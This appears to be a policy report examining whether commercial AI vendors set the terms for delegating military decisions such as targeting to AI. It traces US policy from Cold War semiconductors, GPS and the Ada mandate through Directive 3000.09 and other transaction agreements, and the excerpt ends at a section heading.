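# Whether commercial AI adoption will set the terms for military AI delegation

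## What it means to delegate a military decision to AI, and who can set the terms

Armed forces have begun to hand parts of their planning, intelligence and targeting work to artificial intelligence (AI), and many of the models they use come from companies that built them for civilian customers. Delegation here means handing all or part of a task or judgment in a military decision to an AI system while a person remains formally responsible. Commanders, defense ministries and legislatures all have a claim to decide how much to delegate. The companies also influence this, because they set usage rules, build limits into their software and schedule new versions.

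A staff officer in an army headquarters, for example, may have until evening to propose targets for the next day's strikes. The officer gives four hundred intelligence reports to a commercial language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to answer written requests) and asks for the twenty most valuable targets, ranked, with a reason for each. The model returns the list within minutes. The officer deletes two doubtful entries, compares the top five with recent imagery and sends the list to the commander, who signs it.

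Although people formally made the whole decision, the model determined which reports mattered, whether two sightings were of the same missile launcher, and what "valuable" meant, since the officer never defined it. The model also ranked the targets, which determined the five that got a closer look. The officer and the commander could veto the targets they saw, but not the model's omissions, such as the launcher ranked twenty-first or a line in one report placing a clinic next door to target number seven.

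The US Defense Department, or Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, firmly holds people responsible for such a strike. One of its officials told a reporter for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in 2026 that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command." But operators can be responsible for a decision without having exercised much judgment in it. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), expects this gap to grow: as people hand over more tasks, from analyzing intelligence to choosing targets, they lose the ability to supervise all of them and have to trust the system. Scharre points to 2003, when the US Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were "in the loop" both times, but automation had contributed to their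 not understanding what the system was doing. Because a chatbot doesn't fire missiles as a Patriot battery does, the parallel holds only for the people involved, who had authority over a machine they could not follow.

### Decision support and the four terms of delegation

The officer's chatbot was a decision-support tool, meaning software that finds, ranks, summarizes or recommends for a human decision-maker but does not itself fire a weapon. Decision support comes before a human decides, whereas weapon autonomy concerns what a weapon does by itself after someone has activated it. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, drew a related distinction for the military news site Task & Purpose between AI "supporting" the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI "controlling" it. His distinction sorts tools by who gives the last order. It is a poor measure of delegation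 because a tool can support in Deptula's sense and still make most of the choices.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of a full military decision-support system. It takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares one body of knowledge among many people and connects directly to existing systems. For an officer who directs artillery and missiles, such a system can report likely threats, propose an order of engagement and suggest which unit should fire. It can then write and send the formatted message that assigns the target. A chatbot alone does only some of this, but with either system the human's role can be reduced to approving what it proposes.

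Before an officer hands work to such a tool, someone has to settle four terms of delegation. The first is permitted use, or whether the officer may ask for targets or only for summaries. The second is human review, meaning how much checking the output gets, and from whom, before anyone acts on it. The third is who can change or withdraw the tool, which matters because a new version may rank the same reports differently, or access may stop. The fourth is prior testing, which covers what was checked, and on what kind of data, before the first list reached a commander. This report uses these four terms to assess every period from 1945 to 2026.

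One way to set terms is for a legislature to write them into statute, though the United States has so far done little of that for autonomous weapons. The three provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) require the Secretary of Defense to inform Congress about policy changes, waivers, and the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but none of them limits how such weapons may be used. A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would go further. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, set testing criteria, and create a repository of failures and near misses.

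Policy directives, a ministry's orders to its own staff, rank below statute. Doctrine, the official written guidance on how a military's forces should fight and make decisions, ranks below both and takes time to write. In 2026, a contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, complained that published Australian doctrine had not yet set the standard for a commander who receives a target recommendation from AI. Meanwhile, according to the contributor, Australians deployed beside allies work to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. This is one practitioner's account, and the partner is another military rather than a vendor. It still describes how software can determine practice, since a commander with ninety seconds and no doctrine will use the standard already in the tool.

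Contracts can set terms too, either by adopting the vendor's usage policy (its written rules on what customers may do with the model) or by overriding it. They can also limit the vendor's ability to withdraw the model. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), a presidential memorandum sets out a plan to bar vendors by contract from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The two remaining sources of terms, product design and users' habits, are the least formal. Habits can form because many American units are acquiring and testing decision-support tools on their own, a process Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call organic. They credit it with rapid innovation but warn that it makes coordination and control harder.

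### How a product can set terms without anyone deciding so

Default settings are the simplest way for commercial software to shape a military decision. If the software shows ten results unless someone changes the setting, the officer will consider ten targets. Nobody at headquarters chose that number, and the engineer who did may have been designing for sales staff.

Refusals affect permitted use. A model refuses when it declines a request because of its training or the filters around it. If a model summarizes reports about a bridge but declines to recommend striking it, the officer must make the recommendation alone, and the model's use has a limit that no commander set. Full compliance has an effect too, though a less visible one, because when a model carries out every request, nobody is prompted to ask whether the request was allowed.

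The design of the interface affects how carefully an officer reviews AI recommendations. An officer who can open the underlying report with one click will check more entries than one who has to search another system for it, and a single "approve" button for the whole list encourages less thought than a button for each target. In a scenario from an article in The Cove, the commander sees a recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94 and has ninety seconds to authorize the strike, thirty of which go to the legal adviser. The same article cites the analyst Peter Layton, who argued in 2025 that AI is biased toward what can be counted and toward easier targets over harder ones, and that it encourages the people working with it to accept its suggestions and act on them.

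A vendor can change a tool that the military has already checked by updating it. If the company replaces the model in March, the tests from January don't cover the new one. Lawyers have begun to argue over whether a decision-support system needs a fresh legal review whenever its model is updated, retrained or replaced; the contributor to The Cove wants the Australian military to publish a rule on when to hold one. Licence terms and prices also affect how the military uses a tool, though less visibly. A headquarters that pays per account may buy accounts for planners but not for lawyers, and one that pays per request may skip having a second model check the first.

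Customers can resist all of this. The larger systems let units design their own displays and workflows, and a military can run a product well below its capacity. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American defense company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission on its own. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can step in, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on each engagement. This evidence comes from the manufacturer, which attributes the restraint to the drone's design as well as to operating procedure. Still, the example shows that users may not let a machine do everything it can.

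### Directive 3000.09 and its gaps

The main American policy in this area is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires another update. The directive classifies weapons by the human role in targeting rather than by how advanced the machine is. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon as autonomous if it can choose its targets and attack them on its own after someone has switched it on. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The boundaries are still uncertain. Just Security, for example, finds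 no clear answer on whether a drone swarm sent against one tank formation may hunt the tanks one by one if they scatter before it arrives.

The directive bans neither kind, though it is commonly believed to. It requires that both be designed to let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The US government explained in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. Human judgment here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The Senate committee's draft would add requirements for operators to be able to supervise and stop the system, for fail-safe manual control, and for records of the data and logic behind target selection.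 These requirements concern the machine, so an officer could have a system that meets all of them and still approve a target list without reading it. That may be why NOTUS reported that the bill falls short of detailing what human judgment would look like.

Some weapons need a senior review on top of ordinary testing and legal checks. Three top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Among other things, they verify that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intends, and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Four groups are exempt: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden attack, supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that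 apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Much of this was already in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), but some of the wording relevant to software changed.

| Point | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that are not weapon systems | No express exclusion | Express exclusion |
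| Meaning of "target selection" | Determining that a target "is to be engaged" | Identifying a target "for engagement" |
| Exempt defensive weapons | May not select humans as targets | May select only materiel targets; exemption extends to the defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles |
| Modified weapons | No separate rule on repeat senior review | New senior review if algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
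| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot lift the legal review | Waiver clause has no such exception, though another clause still requires legal reviews |

Breaking Defense reported that some advocates and experts thought the 2023 revision helped weapon developers by turning a vague process into a usable procedure without imposing major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the outlet that the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light."

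The 2023 directive may not cover the staff officer's chatbot. The directive applies to weapon systems and excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems." A chatbot on an office computer carries no munition and launches nothing. If the Pentagon treats it as office software, the directive's rules on human judgment, testing and operator training do not apply. The directive does not define "weapon system" itself and refers readers to the department's dictionary of military terms.

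A lawyer might object that software which feeds targets to a missile battery is part of the battery's weapon system. The requirements would then depend on whether that system is autonomous or semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon must both select and engage targets. The ranking tool doesn't engage targets and the missile doesn't select them, so neither qualifies alone. Together they appear to be semi-autonomous, because that class includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to an operator or prioritize selected ones, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The officer's edits and the commander's signature provide that control. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, but they still need testing, legal review and an interface that trained operators can understand. If the ranking tool doesn't count as part of a weapon, none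 of the directive applies to it.

The new meaning of target selection complicates this reading. The 2012 wording defined selection as the decision to attack, which the commander plainly made. The 2023 wording defines it as identifying a target for engagement, and software that produces a ranked list for tomorrow's strikes comes close to doing that. The 2023 revision therefore brought the definition closer to covering such software, but it also added the exclusion that can exempt it.

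In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still think of autonomous weapons as drones or munitions, although the lethal decision increasingly happens in the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets. They want to close the gap by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage without further human intervention. That definition would cover a fully automatic kill chain but not the staff officer's list, because a human does intervene there, however briefly. Just Security sees a similar problem with AI agents that plan and carry out several steps alongside a human staff and don't fit clearly into the existing categories. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the current text was designed to adapt to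 new technology.

A tool that falls outside the directive is still subject to other rules. The law of war and the rules of engagement bind whoever orders the strike. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles, which the 2023 directive reproduces, apply to the department's AI in general. One of them calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. A general-purpose chatbot fits that principle badly because its selling point is that nobody has to define its use in advance. Unlike the directive's rules for weapons, the principle does not name officials who must approve a system or list what they must verify first.

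### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that commercial adoption determines the terms of delegation. On this view, vendors' products and rules settle what armed forces may hand over, how much review the output gets, who can change the tool and what testing comes first. Law, policy and doctrine come later and mostly formalize what the software has already made normal. The weak form is that commercial adoption shapes the terms by setting the starting points and pace and by making some choices easier and others harder, but governments can overrule it and sometimes do.

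Good evidence for the strong claim, that commercial adoption determines the terms of military delegation, would be a vendor's refusal that ends a use commanders wanted and lawyers had approved, when no substitute is available. Doctrine that copies a product's workflow would also count, as would a force that accepts the vendor's tests in place of its own. Evidence against the claim would include cases in which a military makes a vendor change its rules, switches suppliers at modest cost, or restricts a product to less than it can do, as users of the Altius reportedly did. A few clear cases of this kind would refute the strong claim but not the weaker one that commercial adoption shapes the terms.

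The weak form needs evidence that delegation varies with the tool. Units under the same doctrine might delegate differently because they have different tools, or practice might shift after an update that no commander ordered. The weak form would fail if forces with different rules used the same product on sharply different terms, and each had written its terms before buying anything. Every tool shapes its use a little, so a loosely stated weak form is nearly impossible to refute. It is worth testing only if it specifies which of the four terms moved and by how much.

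Even if doctrine changes after a military adopts a commercial product, the vendor may not have caused the change. Commanders who want faster targeting will look for tools that provide it and may relax review for the same reason. Showing the vendor's influence requires finding a term that the military would not have chosen or did not notice it was accepting. Such terms are hard to find in the public record because a default that nobody questions leaves no document behind, unlike a dispute between a ministry and a company, which reaches the courts and the press. Official reviews are also hard to see. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot count how often senior officials have rejected a system or had it changed.

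## From military technology to commercial supply, 1945 to 2001

For most of the Cold War, suppliers of advanced electronics had little chance of setting terms for the Pentagon, because the government was often the main customer for a new technology and sometimes the only one. Inventions that it funded or bought early later passed into civilian use, a process economists call spin-off. By the 1990s, electronics mostly moved in the other direction, which is called spin-on. Armed forces adopted products that companies had developed for civilian buyers, and accepted some of the sellers' choices along with them.

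### When the government was the first customer

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, a private company, demonstrated an integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon, in 1958. He did so without government funding, and his design did not fit any of the miniaturization programs that the Army, Navy and Air Force were then paying for. The government instead supplied demand. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), Texas Instruments apparently had only military customers in mind, and private buyers were skeptical. IBM, the largest private customer of every major chip maker, left integrated circuits out of its 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile.

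These orders gave the government a say in almost everything about the product. It demanded circuits that withstood radiation and a wide range of temperatures, and it imposed its own reliability program. It also made each supplier share its design with a second manufacturer, so that a missile program would not depend on one company's factory. In return, it paid high prices for the first units and bought in volume, which made the circuits cheaper. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery 2011) cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative output cut the production cost of early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30 percent. Cheaper circuits attracted civilian buyers, who soon outspent the government, as Slomovic's yearly figures show.

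| Year | Government share of US integrated-circuit shipments | Shipments to the federal government ($ million) | Shipments to all other buyers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

The government figures include NASA, the CIA and the atomic energy and aviation agencies, so the military's own share was smaller. The figures for the first three years are estimates. In a second series, from Mowery, the government's share was only 55 percent in 1965, 36 percent in 1969 and 10 percent in 1978. The share falls in both series, but at different speeds.

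Federal purchases grew almost thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968, but the government's influence shrank. A buyer's influence depends less on the size of its order than on what the seller would lose by refusing it. A company that rejected the government's specifications in 1962 had nobody else to sell to, but by 1968 it could still compete for the 63 percent of the market outside government, where the terms were simpler. Military work required extra testing, came in unpredictable quantities, and obliged a supplier to keep making the same chip for the life of a weapon, long after civilian customers had moved on to a better one.

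Mowery writes that by the 1970s, chips built to military specifications often performed worse than civilian chips, although they withstood heat and vibration better. The Pentagon tried to recover its lead with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program, which was initially budgeted at about $200 million and eventually cost nearly $900 million. Slomovic, who wrote while the program was still running, credited it with meeting its first-phase goals but saw little success in getting the chips into weapons. Mowery judges that it failed. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because they feared that the government would put security restrictions on the results. Bell Labs had a similar fear in 1948, and told the military about the transistor only a week before announcing it publicly.

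The government lost control of computer networks later, but more completely. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the ARPANET, which connected its first four sites in 1969. The Pentagon ordered that every computer on the network switch to new protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, on January 1, 1983. Those protocols became the basis of the Internet. After commercial carriers took over the main American network in 1995, no defense official could have given such an order.

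### The reforms of 1994 and 1996

A military specification can prescribe how a contractor makes a product, down to the materials and the inspection of each part. *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, said the Pentagon had been trying to rely less on specifications for more than twenty years, with only modest success. Defense Secretary William Perry argued that the specifications had isolated defense contractors from the rest of American business. The Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement* reported that he blamed them for higher costs, slower responses and weapons with older technology than new commercial products.

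The Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), Perry's memorandum of June 29, reversed the usual order for choosing specifications. An officer buying a field radio now had to begin with a performance specification, which states what the radio must do and leaves the design to the maker. If that was impractical, the officer had to look for an industry standard. The memorandum allowed military specifications only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver," which a senior official had to approve.

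The same memorandum called for contractors to control detailed design where practicable, with the government controlling only what a product had to do. A manufacturer could then change a component without asking, as long as the product still performed as required. Perry also told the services to cut direct oversight by replacing some government testing and inspection with process controls and nongovernment standards. The memorandum made an exception for the Navy's nuclear reactors, whose director could still choose the specifications. Many readers missed such limits and, according to the National Academies, took it as an order to rescind military-unique standards.

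Congress wrote the preference for commercial products into law in October 1994 with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act. The act defined a commercial product as one that a company sells or offers to the general public, including versions with minor changes for the government. Before writing a requirement, a buyer had to research the market to see whether a commercial product would do, or would do if the requirement changed a little. The act also raised the ceiling for simplified purchases from $25,000 to $100,000 and let staff make purchases of up to $2,500 without seeking competing offers.

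The regulations that carried out the act, which the 2025 procurement overhaul later rewrote, went further into matters that now affect AI. They told buyers of commercial products to rely on the seller's own quality assurance in place of most government inspection before delivery. They also told them to accept the software licence that the company customarily gave the public, provided that it was consistent with federal law and met the government's needs. A contracting officer who had once written the terms of use now started from the vendor's and had to find a reason to depart from them. (Other transaction agreements, a separate form of contract for research and prototypes, left nearly every term open to negotiation.)

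The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 made each federal department responsible for buying its own computers, under a chief information officer. Since 1965 a civilian agency, the General Services Administration, had controlled most federal computer purchases, and offices had needed its permission to buy a large system. The act also required officials to ask whether a private company could do the job before investing in a government system, and to buy large systems in smaller increments. The change mattered most for office and business computing, because Congress had exempted computers for weapons and intelligence from the old controls in 1981. Together the two acts also freed sellers of commercial products from handing over certified cost data, so buyers had to judge prices by the market.

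Reformers could draw support from a study of ten contractor sites that the consulting firm Coopers & Lybrand and its partner TASC conducted at Perry's request between March and October 1994. Coopers & Lybrand's *The Department of Defense (DoD) Regulatory Cost Premium* (1994) put the added cost of defense regulation and oversight at 18 percent, based on managers' estimates, activity by activity, of what they would save if they could follow the best commercial practice. The figure covers goods and services in general, not only weapons. Officials at 12 companies had earlier given estimates averaging 19 percent in GAO's *Cost of Products Sold to DOD* (1994).

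Both figures come from companies that stood to gain from lighter rules, and the 18 percent doesn't account for any benefit from the rules. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1996) compared the 18 percent with the results of a trial in which ten contractors looked for actual savings. They found about $119 million on work worth about $9.6 billion, or roughly 1 percent. Some of the rules made good business sense, and contractors would have adopted similar ones anyway. The Pentagon objected that the trial was unfinished and expected more savings, but four of the ten contractors had stopped actively looking for large further savings. The 18 percent is better evidence of how much contractors disliked the rules than of what the government could save by dropping them.

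### Commercial GPS receivers in the Gulf War

The Global Positioning System (GPS) began as a military project. Its satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for the armed forces, accurate to within 20 meters, and an open signal for everyone else. The Pentagon added error to the open signal, a practice called selective availability, so that an enemy using a commercial receiver could determine a position only to within about 100 meters.

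When American forces deployed to the Saudi desert in 1990, they had few military GPS receivers and almost no landmarks to navigate by. The Army got a waiver to buy commercial units, and the GPS program office ordered more than 8,000, according to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Evolution of GPS*. Other troops brought their own or received them from their families. RAND's 1995 study *The Global Positioning System* reports sales of 10,000 receivers by Trimble Navigation and 3,000 by Magellan, and estimates that close to 90 percent of the receivers in the war were commercial. The U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War* reports only about 4,000 Trimble and 1,000 Magellan units in use. Part of the difference may be that some receivers were bought but not deployed.

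The added error would now have misled American soldiers, so the government turned it off for the war, even though it had designed the feature for wartime use.

The permitted uses of GPS expanded out of need, before anyone had planned for them. Crews fixed receivers to vehicles and helicopter instrument panels, sometimes with tape, and commanders used GPS for artillery fire and bombing as well as navigation. Human review was limited because soldiers in featureless desert had little to check a position against. Prior testing was also weak. Kreps (2025) notes in *AI on the Frontline* that soldiers' informal uptake of commercial receivers in the 1990s initially bypassed standard training and maintenance. Tests described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996) found that a one-watt jammer could disrupt a commercial receiver 22 kilometers away. The government nevertheless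 kept control of the service. It owned the satellites, and only the president, or the defense secretary with the president's approval, could decide on the error added to the signal. Trimble could not alter the signal or take back a receiver it had sold.

After the war the government restored the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals, and a debate began over whether to keep it. *The Global Positioning System* advised keeping it as a wartime option, but said it would be useful only if American forces did not depend on civilian receivers, and urged the Pentagon to rely on them less. Air & Space Forces Magazine explained that pressure within the military to end the degradation permanently grew as troops used more commercial receivers. A 1995 National Academies study recommended setting the error to zero immediately. Congress then prohibited the degradation after May 1, 1996, unless the defense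 secretary submitted a plan that included ways to deny GPS to hostile forces, according to the U.S. Congress' *Defense Authorization Conference Report*. President Bill Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, ended it from midnight on May 1, 2000. The official page *Selective Availability* records that the government decided in 2007 to buy its next satellites without the feature.

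The troops' receivers clearly explain the wartime suspension, but they explain the decision of 2000 less well. By the mid-1990s civilian receivers outnumbered military ones by more than ten to one, airlines wanted the error gone, and ground stations that broadcast corrections already let users work around it. The civilian market as a whole had made the policy hard to maintain, and it was also awkward to defend because of the military's own purchases.

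### The rise and end of the Ada mandate

In the 1970s the Pentagon was paying for software in hundreds of programming languages and dialects, each with its own tools and specialists. It held an international competition for a common language, named the winner Ada and adopted it as a military standard in 1980. A 1987 directive required Ada for new defense software unless an official granted a waiver, and Congress added a similar requirement in 1990 where Ada was cost-effective.

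Ada gave the military firm control of changes and testing. The language could change only through a formal revision of the standard, and projects could use only compilers (the programs that turn code into machine instructions) that had passed an official set of tests. Ada compilers also rejected many programming mistakes that compilers for other languages let through. The mandate did not address the other two terms, which were what a program might decide and how carefully a commander had to check the result.

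After Perry's memorandum, some people were unsure whether Ada, as a military standard, now needed a waiver too. A follow-up memorandum in 1994, which Mitch Bassman posted to an online Ada forum, restated the policy that the Pentagon would use commercial software whenever it met the requirement and would write in Ada any software it had to develop for itself. In *Original source for MIL-STD-SDD requested*, Tucker Taft (1994), who was then leading Ada's redesign, assured fellow programmers that the mandate remained in force because Ada was already a commercial standard as well.

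The Pentagon's mandate to use the Ada programming language formally remained, but only for software that no company already sold, and that category kept shrinking. Most civilian programmers learned C or C++, the makers of programming tools followed them, and defense contractors had to compete for the same people. In 1996 a National Research Council committee proposed keeping the mandate for warfighting software and dropping it elsewhere. In April 1997 Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible for the policy, dropped it entirely and let each project choose a language on engineering grounds. The Pentagon gave up its standard because it was too small a customer to sustain an industry around Ada, even though no vendor had refused to sell or threatened to leave.

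### The failure of the USS Yorktown's network

The Navy used the cruiser USS Yorktown to test its Smart Ship program, which aimed to run warships with smaller crews. Ordinary personal computers running Windows NT, an operating system that Microsoft sold mainly to businesses, helped control the engines and fuel and monitor damage. On September 21, 1997, off Virginia, a crew member entered a zero in a database field. A program tried to divide by it, the error brought down the network, and the ship lost propulsion for what the Navy said was two hours and 45 minutes.

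The trade paper Government Computer News reported the failure in July 1998, and a dispute over the cause followed. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer for the Navy, blamed the choice of Windows NT. The paper also quoted him as saying the ship had to be towed to port, which the Navy denied. Ron Redman, a technical official in the program that managed the cruiser's combat system, told the paper that Windows NT had been installed because of political pressure and that Unix was better suited to controlling machinery. The ship's chief engineer at the time, Roderick Fraser, told Scientific American that the fault was in programs from the contractor CAE Electronics, not in the operating system. A former CAE manager accepted the blame on the company's behalf but said the Navy had been running a pre-production version that lacked the finished product's safeguards.

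These explanations are compatible, because a program should reject a zero before dividing by it, and a control network should not let one program's failure stop the engines. On the four terms, the Navy decided to use office software for propulsion, and nothing on board checked the sailor's entry before the system acted on it. Microsoft controlled changes to the operating system, so the Navy would have had to wait for the company to fix any fault in it. The cruise was part of the trial, which counts in the Navy's favor on prior testing, although a test at the pier could have caught the problem. Redman's remark matters most for who set the terms. If it was accurate, the pressure to use a commercial product came from the Navy's superiors, and the vendor only had to offer a popular product.

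### Faster technology or a weaker buyer

Supporters of the reforms could point to the Army's next GPS receiver. A contractor designed it for military use, yet delivered it on time and at low cost, largely because civilian demand had already paid for the research. *The Global Positioning System* repeats this account from the GPS industry's own association, but the account fits the longer history of chips. By the 1980s, a military that insisted on its own designs was paying more for older technology. Buying commercially let it share development costs with millions of other customers and replace equipment at the market's pace.

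Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the government lost capability over the same decades. In their account, it began to outsource technology development by the end of the 1970s and shed its own ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Defense companies then merged into a few dominant firms, competition dwindled and costs failed to fall. The evidence on mergers concerns a different problem, because the firms that merged were mostly traditional weapons makers, whereas commercial suppliers such as Trimble were newcomers that added competition.

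Their point about lost ability is stronger. By its inspector general's count, the Pentagon cut its acquisition workforce roughly in half during the 1990s. Shrinking budgets explain much of that, but the reforms made the cuts easier to justify, because a department that no longer writes detailed specifications needs fewer engineers who can write them. Those engineers were also the ones who could tell whether a seller's tests were any good. The budget savings were immediate, but the department would notice the loss only when a product failed or it needed to check a vendor's claim.

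### Commercial supply and the decision to use force

Commercial supply changed who wrote standards, who tested products and how often new versions arrived, but no company in the three cases gained a say in whether to fire. The president and the defense secretary controlled the accuracy of the GPS signal, Pentagon officials imposed and lifted the Ada mandate, and the Navy chose what to install on its cruiser. These cases contradict the strong claim that vendors determine the terms. They support the weak claim for two of the four terms, because the military gave up some control over testing and over changes to what it had bought.

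This history offers much less evidence about human review. A GPS receiver reported a position, and its user decided what to do there. An error could send a shell to the wrong place, but the receiver did not propose a target. A language model that ranks targets makes some of the judgments that gunners and commanders made themselves in 1991. Kreps compares soldiers' GPS sets with the unvetted AI tools that units now adopt on their own, and the comparison holds for training, maintenance and security checks. It does not extend to choosing whom to attack, because none of the 1990s commercial products in these cases was designed to make that choice.

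The Pentagon's position as a buyer is also different with AI. The government was the whole market for integrated circuits in 1962 and had years to shape them before civilian demand took over. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, observes that commercial industry pays for and drives most AI development, for civilian uses. The Pentagon therefore started out as a minority customer for AI. During the Gulf War, it also owned the satellites that every commercial GPS receiver depended on. When a company runs an AI model on its own computers and sells access to it, the company owns the system that users depend on.

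## New ways of buying software and the first AI contracts, 2001 to 2023

The reforms of the 1990s helped the Pentagon buy finished commercial goods, but software for military intelligence seldom comes finished. Someone has to connect it to military data and test it with its users. The usual contract for such work deterred some technology companies. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), they objected to the long wait for an award, the intellectual property terms and the special accounting system the government required. From the mid-2010s the Pentagon increasingly offered them a more flexible contract, the other transaction agreement.

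### From prototype to production without a new competition

Congress first let the Pentagon use agreements called other transactions in 1989, but only for research by DARPA, the department's agency for advanced technology. It later extended them to the whole department, and to prototypes and production. The Federal Acquisition Regulation supplies most of the terms of an ordinary defense contract, but it doesn't cover other transactions, so the two sides negotiate from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper." According to the Congressional Research Service, ethics and national security rules still apply, but many rules on advertising, competition and pricing do not.

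Suppose the Air Force wants software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. It may use a prototype agreement, a type of "other transaction," if a company that does not typically work for the government takes part, if all the main participants are small businesses or such companies, if industry pays a set share of the cost, or if a senior official approves an exception. A new military application of commercial technology counts as a prototype under the law. Companies compete, the winner adapts its existing program, and Air Force users try it. If the prototype succeeds, the Air Force can order production from the same company without a new competition, through either a second other transaction or an ordinary contract. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), by the nonprofit research organization MITRE, traces this option to the defense act for fiscal year 2015.

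The shortcut makes the first, smaller competition more important. The Army gave Microsoft, which GAO classes as a nontraditional contractor, a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for a military version of its augmented-reality headset. Faults in the hardware and software delayed the program, and the Army later scaled it back. Above certain sums, the department's leaders must state in writing that the work is essential to national security. But according to the Congressional Research Service, it is only best practice, not a requirement, for officials to define success and settle a production price before they choose the winning prototype.

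Software firms like these agreements for reasons beyond the lighter paperwork. Bowne surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI companies and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracts. They preferred agreements they could negotiate quickly and revise as the work went on. Such agreements suit machine learning because developers improve a model by trying it on the customer's data and can't easily promise a fixed result beforehand. Bowne favors wider use of other transactions, and companies would probably prefer fewer rules anyway, but this technical reason doesn't depend on those preferences.

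Spending grew quickly. The figures below cover vaccines, satellites and weapons as well as software. The totals come from GAO, except for one from the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019).

| Fiscal year | Prototype agreements ($ billion) | Production agreements ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not separated | Not separated | 1.8 |
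| 2017 | 2.1 | Not given | Not given |
| 2021 | 15.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 |
| 2022 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 11.8 |
| 2023 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| 2024 | 16.1 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

The 2021 total includes $3.4 billion for the response to COVID-19, which explains much of the drop the next year. In 2017, prototype agreements still made up less than 1 percent of the department's contract spending. CSIS's *Trends in Department of Defense Other Transaction Authority Usage* links the later growth to changes Congress made in the defense acts for 2015 and 2016.

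The Pentagon knows much less about what it got for the money. Its report to Congress for 2023 listed 48 ordinary production contracts that had grown out of prototypes, but GAO found that only seven were ordinary production contracts. GAO also examined 18 weapon programs that had used prototype agreements. Ten planned to return to standard contracts for production because officials wanted to see contractors' costs and avoid overpaying. The sample does not represent all agreements, and it contains weapons and satellites rather than office software. Still, it shows that the military can take back some control after the prototype if it is willing to give up the speed of these agreements.

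### The Defense Innovation Unit and the software pathway

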